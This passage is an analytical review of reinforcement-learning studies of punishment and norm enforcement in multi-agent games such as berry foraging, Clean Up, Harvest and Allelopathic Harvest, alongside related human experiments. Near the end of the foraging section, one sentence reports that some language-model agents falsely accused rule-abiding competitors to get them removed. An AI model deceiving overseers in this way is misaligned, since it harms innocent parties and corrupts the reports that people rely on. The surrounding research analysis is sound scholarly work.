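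Many studies don't allow agents to punish cooperators. *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulates 10,000 Q-learners on a square grid, each playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Cooperators punish all their defecting neighbours with a fixed probability, usually 0.2. Defectors can't punish, and nobody can punish a cooperator. The agents learn whether to cooperate, but not whether to punish.

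Even under these rules, punishment can reduce cooperation. About 47% of agents cooperated when there was no punishment. When cooperators lost 0.4 points for each punishment they imposed, cooperation fell almost to zero with fines below roughly 0.62 but jumped to a high level with larger fines. Cooperators must punish, so agents can avoid this loss only by defecting. The model therefore can't show whether agents would punish the right players if they had the choice.

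The assumption is still common. *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026) uses an external rule to penalise defectors, so no agent gives up reward to impose the penalty. The same paper notes that most work combining punishment with deep reinforcement learning relies on externally defined rules, which limits what agents can learn about punishing.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, partly lift the restriction on whom agents may punish. Their agents may punish anyone in view, and nobody tells them which players are defecting. Each agent first trains a network to detect the moves by another player that would most reduce the agent's own reward. If the network gives a move more than an even share of probability, the move counts as a defection and the agent may punish the player who made it. The agent punishes less often if earlier punishment hasn't made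 the other player defect less.

This worked well in four grid games, and the agents spared players who always cooperated when tested against fixed strategies. But it depended on the trained detector. When Tang and colleagues replaced it with a random one, the group's reward fell from 24.6 to 0.01 in the Coin Game, where two players collect coins and hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. In a foraging game with twelve agents, it fell from 439 to 61. These totals exclude fines and the reward agents gave up to punish, so the groups did badly because the agents played the game itself poorly.

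The detector flags harm to the punisher, which isn't always harm to the group. In the Coin Game, the two mostly coincide. In a game like Gathering, a peaceful player who eats an apple leaves less for its rival, and a detector of this kind might count that as a defection. The method would then direct punishment at competitors, including cooperative ones.

Tang and colleagues also gave several standard learning methods an unrestricted option to punish, but most did not learn to use it effectively. The punisher lost as much as the target and gained no direct reward, so this result agrees with what Dasgupta and Musolesi found under their first scheme. Another method, CNM, gives agents a bonus for punishing in line with the group's consensus. In the Coin Game, this bonus made punishment worth pursuing for its own sake, and both CNM agents ended up punishing every move, good or bad. No behavior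 was safe from punishment, and neither agent learned to collect coins.

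## Why do learning agents punish players who broke no rule?

A punisher in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma sees its target's last move and can't miss, but on a grid it has to notice an offender, get close and hit it before it moves away. With these extra steps, punishment can hit the wrong player, as it does in the berry-foraging game that Köster and colleagues introduced in 2020. An agent in that game loses points and gains nothing by hitting an innocent player, yet untrained agents often do it, and some trained ones start doing it again.

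### A poison that takes 100 steps to work

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of the experiment. Eight agents, drawn from a population of twelve independent learners, forage for 1,000 steps among berries of 24 colours. One colour is poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, each berry it eats earns only 1 point instead of the usual 4. Nothing on the screen shows that the agent is poisoned, and by the time the poison takes effect, the agent has eaten many other berries that could be the cause.

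A rough calculation, not taken from the paper, shows why agents struggle to learn this. Suppose an agent eats a berry every ten steps and swallows the poison at step 100. From step 200 onwards it eats 80 berries, each worth 3 points less than normal, and so loses 240 points. But these agents have a discount factor of 0.99, which shrinks the loss to about 11 points as valued at step 100. A 35-point fine 20 steps after the agent swallows the poison would count for about 29, so it would influence what the agent learns more than the much larger loss does.

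The training method makes the poison even harder to trace. The networks learn from stretches of 100 steps, so a poisonous meal and its first ill effect don't appear in the same stretch. An agent can link them only through its memory and its estimates of future reward.

Köster's group trained separate populations under three sets of rules:

| Condition | Berries that mark the eater | Populations |
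|---|---|---|
| No rule | none | 5 |
| One rule | the poisonous berry | 15 |
| Two rules | the poisonous berry and one harmless berry | 15 |

The mark is a change of colour that only other players see. It is the same for both berries and disappears once somebody hits the marked player. The researchers call the rule against the harmless berry a "silly rule" because the only consequence of breaking it is punishment.

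### When is it worth firing?

A hit costs the shooter 20 points, and a marked target brings back 35, for a net gain of 15. Let $p$ be the share of an agent's hits that land on marked players. Firing pays on average if

$$15p - 20(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{20}{35} = \frac{4}{7}$$

More than four in seven targets must therefore be marked, and somewhat more than that once the time spent chasing them is included. The threshold is the number of points deducted for each hit divided by the number awarded for a correct one. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's second scheme it was five in six, so agents in the foraging game can make more mistakes and still gain points. If they lost only 5 points per hit here, one marked target in seven would be enough, and they would have much less reason to check for a mark before firing. Köster and colleagues say the large deduction matters because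 it keeps punishment from becoming too attractive. They suggest it could stand in for other players punishing those who hit the innocent, which the game leaves out.

As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, punishers have to choose their targets more carefully as offenders become rarer. If only one player in ten within range is marked, an agent has to be 12 times as likely to hit a marked player as an unmarked one to break even.

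A correct hit lowers the group's score by 20 points and a wrong one by 55, so punishment benefits the group only if it changes what agents eat. In the illustration above, preventing one early poisoning saves 240 points, enough to offset 12 correct hits but only four wrong ones.

A wrong hit also misleads its target. Players can't see their own marks, so being hit is their main evidence of what is forbidden, and a player who is hit after eating a permitted berry may learn to avoid the wrong thing. Working out rules from punishment is hard enough that *NormGym* (2026) tests whether a newcomer can infer a community's hidden norm from the sanctions it sees and receives.

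### The order in which agents learn

Early in training, the agents shoot at random and hit marked and unmarked players alike. They first learn to stop hitting unmarked players, which quickly raises the group's total reward.

Hits on unmarked players fell fastest in the game without rules, where no hit earns points. In the other games, a hit sometimes earns 15 points, and an agent that hasn't yet learned to recognise the mark can't tell why. So a reward for correct punishment can prolong misdirected punishment. The two-rule populations, which had the most marked players to practise on, also began with more hits on unmarked players.

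Even an agent that recognises the mark can make mistakes. It sees every player as a single coloured pixel, and its target may move away while another player steps into the beam. The mark also disappears once somebody hits the marked player. If two agents go after the same offender, the faster one earns 15 points and the slower one may hit a player who is no longer marked and lose 20. Köster's group doesn't report how often this happens, but stresses that the errors arise from the difficulty of the task, whereas many models of punishment add mistakes as random noise.

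Next, agents get better at hitting marked players. These hits increase steeply even though agents spend less time marked, so agents must be hitting offenders at a higher rate. This happens after they have mostly stopped hitting innocent players. The pattern is good evidence of norm-enforcing punishment, although the published graphs show the number of hits, not hits per opportunity to fire.

Agents learned to leave the forbidden berries alone only after that. Hits on marked players and the number of forbidden berries eaten declined together, which suggests that punishment became rarer because there were fewer offences. Agents learned to avoid the poison under either set of rules, but never without rules. After the early stage of learning, groups with either set of rules also earned more than groups without rules, even counting the losses from punishment.

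Agents can hit fewer innocent players without having learned to tell them from offenders. In *Altared Environments*, Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues built a planting game in which one berry colour is approved. A shooter earns 10 points for hitting a player who shows any other colour and loses 10 for hitting one who shows the approved colour, so it breaks even when half its targets are offenders. In some populations the rule was hidden, and in others a display in the middle of the map, the "altar", showed the approved colour to any agent that stepped on it.

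Wrong hits fell in both versions. With the altar, correct hits kept increasing, but with the hidden rule, agents gave up punishing in general, which is partly how they avoided mistakes. Trivedi and colleagues also found that agents often fired at empty ground, which carried no penalty. In Köster's game, too, a shot that hits nobody only uses up time, so an agent that habitually fires carelessly is penalized only when it hits somebody.

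### Relapses under a single rule

In the 2020 version of the foraging study, some populations with one rule learned to hit only marked players but later went back to hitting many unmarked ones, while the populations with two rules stayed accurate.

These relapses are odd because the shooter loses 20 points for every wrong hit, which ought to discourage such hits. Köster and colleagues point out that such instability is common in deep reinforcement learning, where a network can lose a skill while adjusting to something else. They suggest that agents with two rules may have learned accurate punishment more thoroughly because they had more practice.

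Late in training, the two-rule agents ate fewer forbidden berries in total than the one-rule agents, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden, and they also punished fewer offenders. They were therefore getting less practice at that stage. If practice prevented the relapses, it must have been their early practice, and it must have left them with a more durable skill.

The evidence for the relapses is also weak. The 2020 version shows them in curves for separate populations, without a statistical test. The main text of the 2022 version shows averages and doesn't mention relapses. An average over 15 populations could easily hide a few that relapsed, so the omission isn't evidence against the finding, but it also doesn't confirm that the difference between one rule and two is reliable.

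### Can a pointless rule provide useful practice?

There is better evidence that the extra rule helped agents avoid poison. The explanation is that agents must learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately, but chasing and hitting a marked player takes the same skill whatever that player ate. Agents that punish each other over a harmless berry therefore get better at punishing those who eat the poisonous one. When punishment is faster and more reliable, offenders can more easily connect it with eating the poisonous berry.

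To see whether groups gained overall, Köster and colleagues split training into ten periods and compared the total rewards of the one-rule and two-rule populations. The two-rule populations did better in the middle of training:

| Period | Difference between conditions | Significant after correcting for ten comparisons? |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | t(28) = 3.94, p = 0.0005 | yes |
| Fifth | t(28) = 3.26, p = 0.003 | yes |
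| Sixth | t(28) = 2.43, p = 0.022 | no |

The gain is temporary. Agents with two rules continued to spend less time poisoned, but the group also keeps losing 20 points whenever somebody punishes a player for eating a harmless berry. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021), an earlier manuscript of the 2022 paper, acknowledges that such losses weigh strongly against the usefulness of silly rules in the real world.

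Because the experimenters decided which populations got the extra rule, the comparison shows that the rule helped, but not that practice was the reason. The 2022 paper's evidence for practice comes mainly from differences between populations with the same rules. Under one rule, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth (r = −0.79, p = 0.0004). Under two rules, the relationship was weaker and not significant (r = −0.39, p = 0.15).

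The researchers also tested agents individually, taking copies from 20 points in training, switching off learning and putting each copy in an empty room with one berry or one marked player for up to 30 steps. Agents from the two-rule populations were quicker to hit the marked player and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. Here, too, populations whose agents were quick to punish early in training were less inclined to eat the poisonous berry later. This correlation was clear under one rule (r = −0.86) and less certain under two (r = −0.46, p = 0.085).

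These tests rule out that agents ate less poison only because of the players around them at the time. But some populations may learn everything faster than others, which would produce the same correlations. The tests also never placed an agent with an unmarked player. An agent that fired at everyone would have looked like an excellent enforcer, so the results can't show whether the second rule made agents more discriminating or just quicker to fire.

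A more direct test would keep the single rule and add a few scripted players who always carry the mark. If a second rule helps because it gives agents practice, these players should speed up learning and prevent relapses just as well.

The 2020 version varied the game, which is a less direct test. The benefit of the extra rule depended on the number of players (p = 0.02), the number of berry types (p = 0.04) and the delay before the poison took effect (p = 0.004). It tended to be larger in more crowded games, where offenders are easier to reach, and in games where the poison is harder to identify. This fits the practice explanation, but the pattern was uneven, and the benefit was largest with eight players, the default. The researchers measured the benefit in the periods where the extra rule had helped most in the default game, which may have favoured the default setting.

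An older argument is that silly rules help by giving group members more chances to see whether others punish violations, rather than by providing practice. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, simulated groups of 100 members who had to decide whether to stay, which was worthwhile only if more than half of the others would punish a violation. When members were unsure about enforcement and the rules were only a small burden to uphold, about three quarters of the groups in which 90% of interactions involved silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. But if members already had a good idea of how many others would punish, silly rules only added to the burden and made groups more likely to collapse.

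In that model, nobody ever punishes the wrong player. The model gives a reason why a group might benefit from pointless rules, but no reason to expect those rules to make punishment more accurate.

### Mistakes without a motive

Hits on players who broke no rule in the foraging game are probably not aggression. The beam doesn't remove anyone, and berries grow back so readily that agents hardly compete for them.

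The wrong hits are not good evidence of antisocial punishment either. An unmarked player in this game isn't a cooperator in the usual sense, because avoiding the poison mainly helps the player who avoids it. Eating a poisonous berry doesn't harm the other players, and it benefits potential punishers, since the first to hit a marked player earns 15 points.

That reward is the experiment's main limitation. Köster and colleagues say they haven't shown that punishment would arise without it. Their agents also don't have to agree on what to punish, as they would if the group formed its own norms. The results show how agents with a clear rule and a good reason to follow it can still punish the wrong players, at least until they learn to recognise and hit the right ones.

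More practice wouldn't stop agents from accusing innocent players if they gained by it. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) found that some language-model agents falsely reported rule-abiding competitors to get them removed.

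## Can a group learn to enforce a harmful norm?

In the berry-foraging game, the experimenters chose the forbidden berries and rewarded agents for punishing whoever ate them. Vinitsky and colleagues let the group determine whom to punish. Their agents earned a bonus for zapping the kind of player that the group already tended to zap. This helped groups cooperate in both games tested, but the bonus itself doesn't favour helpful norms over harmful ones.

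### How the Classifier Norm Model works

The Classifier Norm Model (CNM) adds two things to an ordinary actor-critic agent: a network that predicts whom the group will zap, and a reward for going along with the prediction. Training works as follows:

1. Whenever an agent has a chance to zap another, all agents receive a record of what that agent saw and whether it fired.
2. Each agent trains its own classifier on these records. The classifier takes a single image and estimates how likely the group is to zap the player in view.
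3. When an agent has a chance to zap someone, its classifier's prediction becomes one of the inputs to its policy.
4. If the agent fires, it gains or loses points depending on whether the classifier predicted a zap.
5. After a fixed number of steps, the experimenters freeze the classifiers, while the policies go on learning.

If $\Psi$ is the classifier's output, the extra reward is

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if the agent zaps and } \Psi \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if the agent zaps and } \Psi < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it holds fire} \end{cases}$$

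In the version of Clean Up used here, the bonus $\alpha$ is 1 and the penalty $\beta$ is 2, so a zap that matches the prediction earns as much reward as an apple. In Allelopathic Harvest, they are 0.2 and 0.4. Since the penalty is twice the bonus in both games, an agent gains reward from zapping only if more than two thirds of its zaps match. Agents see only the records of who zapped whom, not one another's rewards or policies.

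### From a small difference to a norm

Agents let most chances to zap go by, so a classifier trained in the usual way could be right nearly every time by always predicting "no zap". To prevent this, the training procedure samples 32 zaps and 1,024 missed chances from each batch and gives the two sets equal total weight. With that weighting, the ideal output for a scene $x$ is

$$\Psi(x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{zap})}{P(x \mid \text{zap}) + P(x \mid \text{no zap})}$$

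This is at least 0.5 exactly when agents zap in scenes like $x$ at least as often as average. The classifier therefore picks out the players whom agents zap more than average, even if only slightly.

Suppose half of all chances to zap involve free-riders and half involve cooperators, and barely trained agents happen to zap 12% of the free-riders and 10% of the cooperators. The average is 11%, and the classifiers' ideal outputs are about 0.52 for free-riders and 0.47 for cooperators. Every agent then gains points by zapping free-riders and loses points by zapping cooperators. As the agents adjust, the gap between the two rates widens and the classifiers become more certain. If the initial rates had been reversed, the same process would have rewarded agents for zapping cooperators.

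Vinitsky and colleagues saw signs of this feedback. With the bonus, the classifiers became accurate sooner because agents changed their behaviour to match the predictions. But a classifier can be just as accurate in a group that zaps its most helpful members.

### A choice between norms

Both games offer more than one way to cooperate, and agents have to settle on the same one.

In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents share a map with 384 places where red, green or blue berries grow. Each colour grows faster the larger its share of the map, and agents can replant berries in another colour. Eight agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other. The other eight get 2 points for a green berry and 1 for any other.

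In this version of Clean Up, the river contains two kinds of pollution. Apples stop growing if there are equal amounts of both, so agents have to concentrate on cleaning one kind. The two kinds are interchangeable, so neither choice is worse for the group. (The printed formula instead has apples growing at almost the same rate whatever the agents clean. Dividing the product of the two kinds' shares by 0.25 before raising it to the tenth power, instead of multiplying by 0.25 afterwards, makes the formula match the description.)

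The choice of berry does matter. The total supply of berries is proportional to the sum of the squares of the three colours' shares, so a map of one colour produces three times as many as an even mix. If all agents eat equally and take whatever berries they come across, the group's reward is:

| Berries on the map | Supply (even mix = 1) | Average points per berry | Group reward (even mix = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
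| Even mix | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| All blue | 3 | 1 | 2.25 |
| All red or all green | 3 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

A norm of planting blue is therefore much better than no norm, but a third worse than a norm of planting red or green. It is also hard to escape. If a share $x$ of a blue map turns red, the group's reward relative to an all-blue map is

$$(1-x)^2 + 1.5x^2$$

The group's income falls from 1 to 0.6 when 40% of the berries are red and doesn't return to 1 until 80% are. The first agents to plant red would therefore lower the group's income, even though a complete switch would make half the agents better off and nobody worse off. Zapping these agents protects the group's current income but keeps the group from reaching a higher one.

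### What the bonus changed

Vinitsky and colleagues compared CNM agents with agents that learned the same way but had no classifier bonus. They ran Allelopathic Harvest 20 times and the Clean Up variant 10 times. With the bonus, the most common berry colour made up more than half of the map on average, and groups in Clean Up concentrated on one kind of pollution. The groups also collected more reward in both games, not counting the bonus. The paper plots these gains but doesn't state their size, and it shows each run's mix of colours but doesn't count how many runs settled on each colour.

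The bonus also changed whom agents zapped. In Allelopathic Harvest, they became more likely to zap free-riders than players who had planted the dominant colour, especially early in training. In Clean Up, this difference was noisier and appeared later. The difference was even larger when players who worked towards the runner-up option were compared with those who worked towards the dominant one. The agents were therefore punishing players who did useful work towards an option the group hadn't settled on. This helps a group that has chosen well, but in a group that had settled on blue, agents would punish the players planting something better.

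The researchers then changed parts of the model, using only the Clean Up variant because it has fewer agents and runs faster.

When each classifier learned only from zaps its own agent had received, groups did better than without the bonus but worse than with public records. The classifiers had fewer examples, so the norm took longer to learn and was less clear. When the bonus and the penalty were both 0.9, returns fell slightly but stayed above those of the comparison agents. At 0.9, an agent still gains overall if zapping against the prediction earns it an extra apple, so the norm didn't depend on making every such zap a loss.

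Freezing the classifiers mattered most. Vinitsky and colleagues normally froze them after 50 million steps in Clean Up and 100 million in Allelopathic Harvest. When the classifiers kept learning in Clean Up, returns rose steeply and then quickly fell.

They offer two possible explanations. Once nobody free-rides any more, a classifier may forget that the group used to punish free-riding. Or agents may stop free-riding before they stop firing at random, so that most of the remaining zaps hit cooperators and the classifiers learn to recommend zapping them.

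The way the classifier is trained makes the second explanation more plausible. It flags players whom agents zap more than average, and even in a group of only cooperators, some will be zapped more than average, perhaps because they stand nearer the apples or are just unlucky. A classifier that keeps learning can then flag those cooperators, and the bonus gives agents a reason to zap them over a slight difference. A successful norm would then have led to antisocial punishment. But Vinitsky and colleagues say they can't definitively establish the cause, and they don't report whom the agents were zapping as returns fell.

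### Boyd and Richerson's argument

In their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued that this problem is general.

A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Suppose a custom requires each member of a group to do something that costs the member $c$, and that $m$ others each fine anyone who doesn't do it by $f$. Obeying is worthwhile if

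$$mf > c$$

The inequality does not include the custom's effect on the group. If ten members each impose a fine of 3, they can enforce any custom that costs less than 30 to follow, such as cleaning a river or polluting it.

Someone still has to impose the fines, and Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe the second-order free-rider problem that arises when members leave the punishing to others. Boyd and Richerson avoided this problem by having punishers also punish those who fail to punish. If punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by $k$, it is then worthwhile when $mf > k$, and this condition is again the same whatever the custom is.

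This second step is open to dispute. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015) notes that in an earlier model by Boyd and Richerson, punishers punished only free-riders, and a good deal of cooperation survived. The "anything else" result came from the model with punishment for non-punishers, and the 2015 paper doubts that real people behave that way.

The objection has little force against CNM agents, however people behave. The bonus already rewards these agents for punishing, so they don't need the threat of a fine. Because the bonus replaces the assumption that critics doubt, the conclusion that punishment can support almost any behaviour applies more easily to these agents than to people.

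### People who enforced a wasteful norm

Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues tested Boyd and Richerson's claim on 232 students in Melbourne in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017). The students played 20 rounds of a game in groups of four. As in Herrmann's experiments, players could put tokens into a common project and then pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. But in one version, each token put into the project returned only 0.2 tokens to each member, or 0.8 in total, so the group did best if nobody contributed.

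Players contributed an average of 3.4 tokens per round when they could punish and 0.7 when they couldn't (p = 0.007). The extra contributions cost each player 10.8 tokens over the whole game, not counting what the group spent on punishment. Most of the punishment went to the players who wasted the fewest tokens. In each round, players who contributed less than their group's average received 1.20 punishment points, while players who contributed more received 0.35.

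Revenge is an unlikely explanation, because players' labels were reshuffled every round and players never learned who had punished whom. A second experiment suggests that a norm played a role. Abbink and colleagues showed the rules to 115 other people and paid them for guessing the most common rating of each contribution. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate. Among those who also saw records of games with punishment, people who saw more punishment gave harsher ratings to contributing nothing (rank correlation −0.665).

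People can therefore use punishment to enforce behaviour that makes their group poorer. This differs slightly from punishing cooperators, because a player who contributed nothing in this game helped the group without sacrificing anything. The students probably also brought the norm with them. Sharing is usually good, and they seem to have applied a familiar rule in a game where it did harm. CNM agents start without such a rule, so their norm has to come from the early zaps.

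### Could agents learn to punish cleaners?

Suppose that in Clean Up, agents initially zapped cleaners slightly more often than free-riders. The classifiers would learn to predict zaps at cleaners, and the bonus would make agents zap them more often. Cleaning would then break the group's own rules, so zapping a cleaner would be norm-enforcing punishment by the group's standard, but antisocial punishment to anyone who counts cleaning as cooperation.

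Such a norm would be easier to sustain than a norm in favour of cleaning. Free-riding already gives an individual more reward than cleaning, so agents would obey the norm even with little enforcement. In the inequality above, $c$ would be negative. Freezing the classifiers would make the norm permanent, so other agents would zap an agent that tried cleaning later in training, even if the group badly needed clean water.

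The experiments with CNM don't show a group learning to enforce a harmful norm. That possibility is an inference from how the bonus works. In both games, the norms instead raised returns on average. Vinitsky and colleagues say they can't fully explain why, and that in other games the method might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

The good results may be partly due to where the players stand. Early on, agents that zap others only to get at the apples would hit free-riders in the orchard more often than cleaners at the river, and the bonus could turn this aggression into a useful norm. In Harvest, the player nearest the apples may be the one sparing them, so the same process could produce a harmful norm. Restraint would also be hard to detect there with a CNM classifier, which uses only a single image.

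In the closest result with learning agents, Tang and colleagues' CNM agents ended up punishing every move in the Coin Game, good or bad. A norm that forbids everything harms the group, but it doesn't single out cooperators. The norm may have arisen because a classifier that finds no pattern gives outputs near 0.5, so small errors determine whether its output favors punishment.

A direct test would add scripted players to Clean Up that zap only cleaners, remove them shortly before the classifiers freeze, and check whether the other agents keep zapping cleaners. The test would also need to add a few players who always clean to the trained groups, because a successful norm against cleaning would leave no cleaners to zap, and the group would look like any other group of free-riders. Vinitsky and colleagues mention one run of Allelopathic Harvest that fell back into full free-riding late in training.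 A similar test could show whether its agents had only stopped planting or would also have punished anyone who started again.

### Do groups with bad norms die out?

The usual reply to Boyd and Richerson is that groups with harmful norms do worse and lose out to others. According to *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* (2022), punishment and reputation can preserve food taboos, clothing customs and even damaging practices such as female genital cutting, while competition between groups favours norms that benefit the group. This competition can happen without war or extinction, because people can copy the customs of a more prestigious group or move to it.

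The argument is about which norms survive in the long run, so it doesn't imply that competition will make the members of a group punish more wisely. In the experiments reported in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* (Rebers and Koopmans, 2012), people punished defectors more when their group was competing with another, but competition didn't change how much they punished cooperators.

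*The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) simulates selection of this kind with learning agents. In one of its games, each agent repeatedly chooses to be a forager, hunter, cleaner or soldier. Hunting gives a higher reward than foraging, but only if enough neighbours also hunt. Cleaners and soldiers get no direct reward, although the settlement may need them to remove waste and prevent theft. The agents learn from their own rewards, and without sanctions they all become foragers.

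A table shared by the whole group, rather than each agent's own choice, sets how much an agent in one role gives to or takes from a neighbour in another. Under one such norm, hunters take 1.45 points from foragers and give 0.60 to cleaners. These sanctions move points between agents, whereas a zap only destroys them. Yaman and colleagues note that the right table could lead agents to adopt any behaviour, which is essentially Boyd and Richerson's conclusion.

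The tables become useful because an outer process selects them. It starts with a random table, makes small changes, lets a group learn its roles under the new table, and keeps that table if it scores better. The score is the group's average payoff minus a penalty for each rule. Groups with the resulting norms did better than both selfish agents and agents whose rewards also depended on their neighbours' payoffs.

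Even so, selection often failed in a second game, where herders share a pasture that can't recover once they have stripped it. In two of the game's five versions, only 4 of 30 searches and 7 of 30 searches found norms that preserved the pasture. Selection can only choose among the norms that turn up, and small changes to a bad norm may not lead to a good one. The same problem arises with the blue berries, because partial reform makes the group worse off.

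The CNM experiments have no such outer process. Each run trains one group, and its agents keep their frozen classifiers even if the group in another run earns twice as much. Low returns can still change the agents' policies, but each agent learns only from its own reward, which includes the bonus. If a norm against cleaning lowers the whole group's returns, no single agent can fix that by ignoring the norm, because its cleaning would mostly benefit the others and get it zapped.

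Displacement could occur among learners if a designer trained several groups side by side and regularly replaced the classifiers or policies of the poorest group with copies from the richest. The groups would have to stay separate long enough to develop different norms. The designer would also have to compare them by the apples or berries they collected, excluding the bonus, because a group that consistently zapped its cleaners could otherwise look successful. Choosing the best of 20 finished runs would be a crude version of this process.

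This kind of selection would probably remove a norm against cleaning, because groups without it would eat more apples. A norm of planting blue could last longer. By the estimate above, groups that plant blue earn more than twice as much as groups with no norm, so they would displace those groups and lose only to groups that had settled on red or green.

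## Do agents that compare their rewards with others' punish cooperators?

CNM agents earn a bonus for zapping whomever the group tends to zap. Comparing rewards can give agents another reason to zap. Hughes and colleagues gave their agents a dislike of earning less than others, which they liken to envy, or of earning more, which they liken to guilt. They argue that envy leads cooperators to punish defectors. But envy depends on how much another player earns, whether that player cooperates or defects, and sometimes a cooperator earns the most.

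### Envy and guilt as extra rewards

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the underlying formula in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games. If player $i$ in a group of $N$ earns $r_i$, its utility is

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of envy and $\beta$ the strength of guilt. In a grid game, players rarely eat at the same moment, so a step-by-step comparison would mostly show who had just swallowed an apple. Hughes's group therefore compares *smoothed rewards*, which are running totals that fade:

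$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ controls how fast old rewards fade. At each step, an agent learns from its ordinary reward minus penalties for envy and guilt, which are computed from everyone's smoothed rewards. All agents can see these smoothed rewards. The strongest results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

The experiments used groups of five and compared these agents with ordinary actor-critic learners:

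| Added motive | Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| Envy | large improvement, even with one envious agent in five | no more cooperation |
| Guilt | small improvement when all five have it | large improvement |

In Clean Up, two of the five guilty agents typically did most of the cleaning. Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning is the quickest way for a guilty agent to narrow its lead, because it makes apples grow for the others. This works only if most of the group is guilty, since selfish agents can exploit guilty ones.

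In Harvest, envious agents kept the apples growing by fining one another. Their groups ate many more apples than groups of ordinary learners, but each fine took 50 points from the target and 1 from the shooter, so the groups lost a large part of the gain.

Fines help less in Clean Up because they don't make cleaning more rewarding. Envy may even discourage cleaning. With the settings that Demir and colleagues use, smoothed rewards fade by 11% per step. At that rate, with $\alpha = 5$ and five players, envy lowers an agent's total reward by about 11 points for each apple eaten by a player who is ahead of it. An envious cleaner therefore makes itself worse off by growing apples for the others.

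### What an envious agent gains from a fine

Take five envious agents, four with a smoothed reward of 2 and one with 6. Each of the four is behind one player by 4 points, so it loses

$$\frac{5}{4} \times (6 - 2) = 5$$

points per step. If one of them fines the leader, the leader's smoothed reward drops to −44 and that source of envy disappears. The shooter pays 1 point, which puts it 1 point behind each of the other three and costs it 3.75 in envy. It therefore loses 4.75 points at that step instead of 5.

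The immediate gain is only 0.25, but it grows. If everyone keeps earning at the same rate and smoothed rewards fade by 11% per step, the leader's smoothed reward takes about 22 steps to get back above 2. The other three agents gain more than the shooter because they are rid of the envy without giving up any reward, so each does better if another one fires.

This calculation is the same whether the leader stripped a patch or left apples to grow and came back for them later. Hughes and colleagues tested something close to this in a small game called Take apples. Two players are in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples. The poorer player can press a button that removes all the uncollected apples from the richer player's room. Envious agents pressed it, although they gained no apples by doing so and the richer player had done nothing except start with more.

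In this example, a single fine can also start a fight. The former leader is now at −44, far behind everyone else, and loses about 229 points per step to envy. It can reduce that loss by about 54 points by giving up 1 point to fine one of the agents at 2. Fining the agent that fined it would help slightly less, so it has no reason to prefer its attacker to a bystander. The fines soon become the largest source of inequality in the game.

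### Does envy single out defectors?

The supplement also gives a theoretical argument for why envy should help. Let $c$ be a cooperator's short-term payoff and $d$ a defector's, with $d > c$, and let $x$ of the $N$ players cooperate. In a large group, a cooperator is behind the average player by $(d-c)(1 - x/N)$. Envy and fines cost a cooperator $b_C$ times this gap, and fines cost a defector $b_D$ times the same gap. (The paper uses $\beta$ for both constants, but they are not the weight on guilt.) The payoffs become

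$$\tilde{C} = c - b_C(d-c)\left(1 - \frac{x}{N}\right), \qquad \tilde{D} = d - b_D(d-c)\left(1 - \frac{x}{N}\right)$$

so cooperating pays more than defecting if

$$(b_D - b_C)\left(1 - \frac{x}{N}\right) > 1$$

Hughes and colleagues assume that $b_D$ is larger than $b_C$, because agents especially target defectors. Under the inequality, even the first player gains by cooperating only if $b_D$ exceeds $b_C$ by more than 1. If it exceeds it by 2, players gain by cooperating until half the group does. If the two are equal, defectors keep their full advantage, and if cooperators lose more than defectors, that advantage grows.

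The paper gives two reasons to expect defectors to be the main targets. First, the behaviour that keeps an envious agent from punishing a player may itself be cooperative. In Harvest, a player who stays away from a crowded patch avoids fines and also spares the apples. Second, agents who fire avoid hitting each other for fear of retaliation. This protects players who shoot back, whether or not they cooperate.

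The assumption is most plausible while defectors are earning the most. A player that harvests a patch quickly has a high smoothed reward while it is doing the damage, so envious agents have a reason to fine it then. Timing seems to matter, because the benefit disappeared when Hughes's group delayed the envy signal in Harvest.

But eating fast in a dense patch, which does little harm, raises a player's smoothed reward as much as eating the last apples in a sparse one. Smoothed rewards also fade, so a player who destroyed a patch 50 steps ago and has found nothing since has a lower smoothed reward than a cooperator who is now harvesting the apples it spared. The lone armed agent in the earlier Harvest experiment, which conserved its own territory and earned more than the players who stripped the rest, would have been an obvious target for envious neighbours.

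The published results don't show how often this happens, because the paper doesn't report who was fined. It reports the group's reward, along with the number of apples eaten and how long they lasted in Harvest, and the waste cleaned and the equality of rewards in Clean Up. It describes a single envious agent fining defectors and illustrates this with a video, but doesn't give the rates at which cooperators and defectors within range were fined. As with the removal beam, the recovery of the apples doesn't show whom the agents hit.

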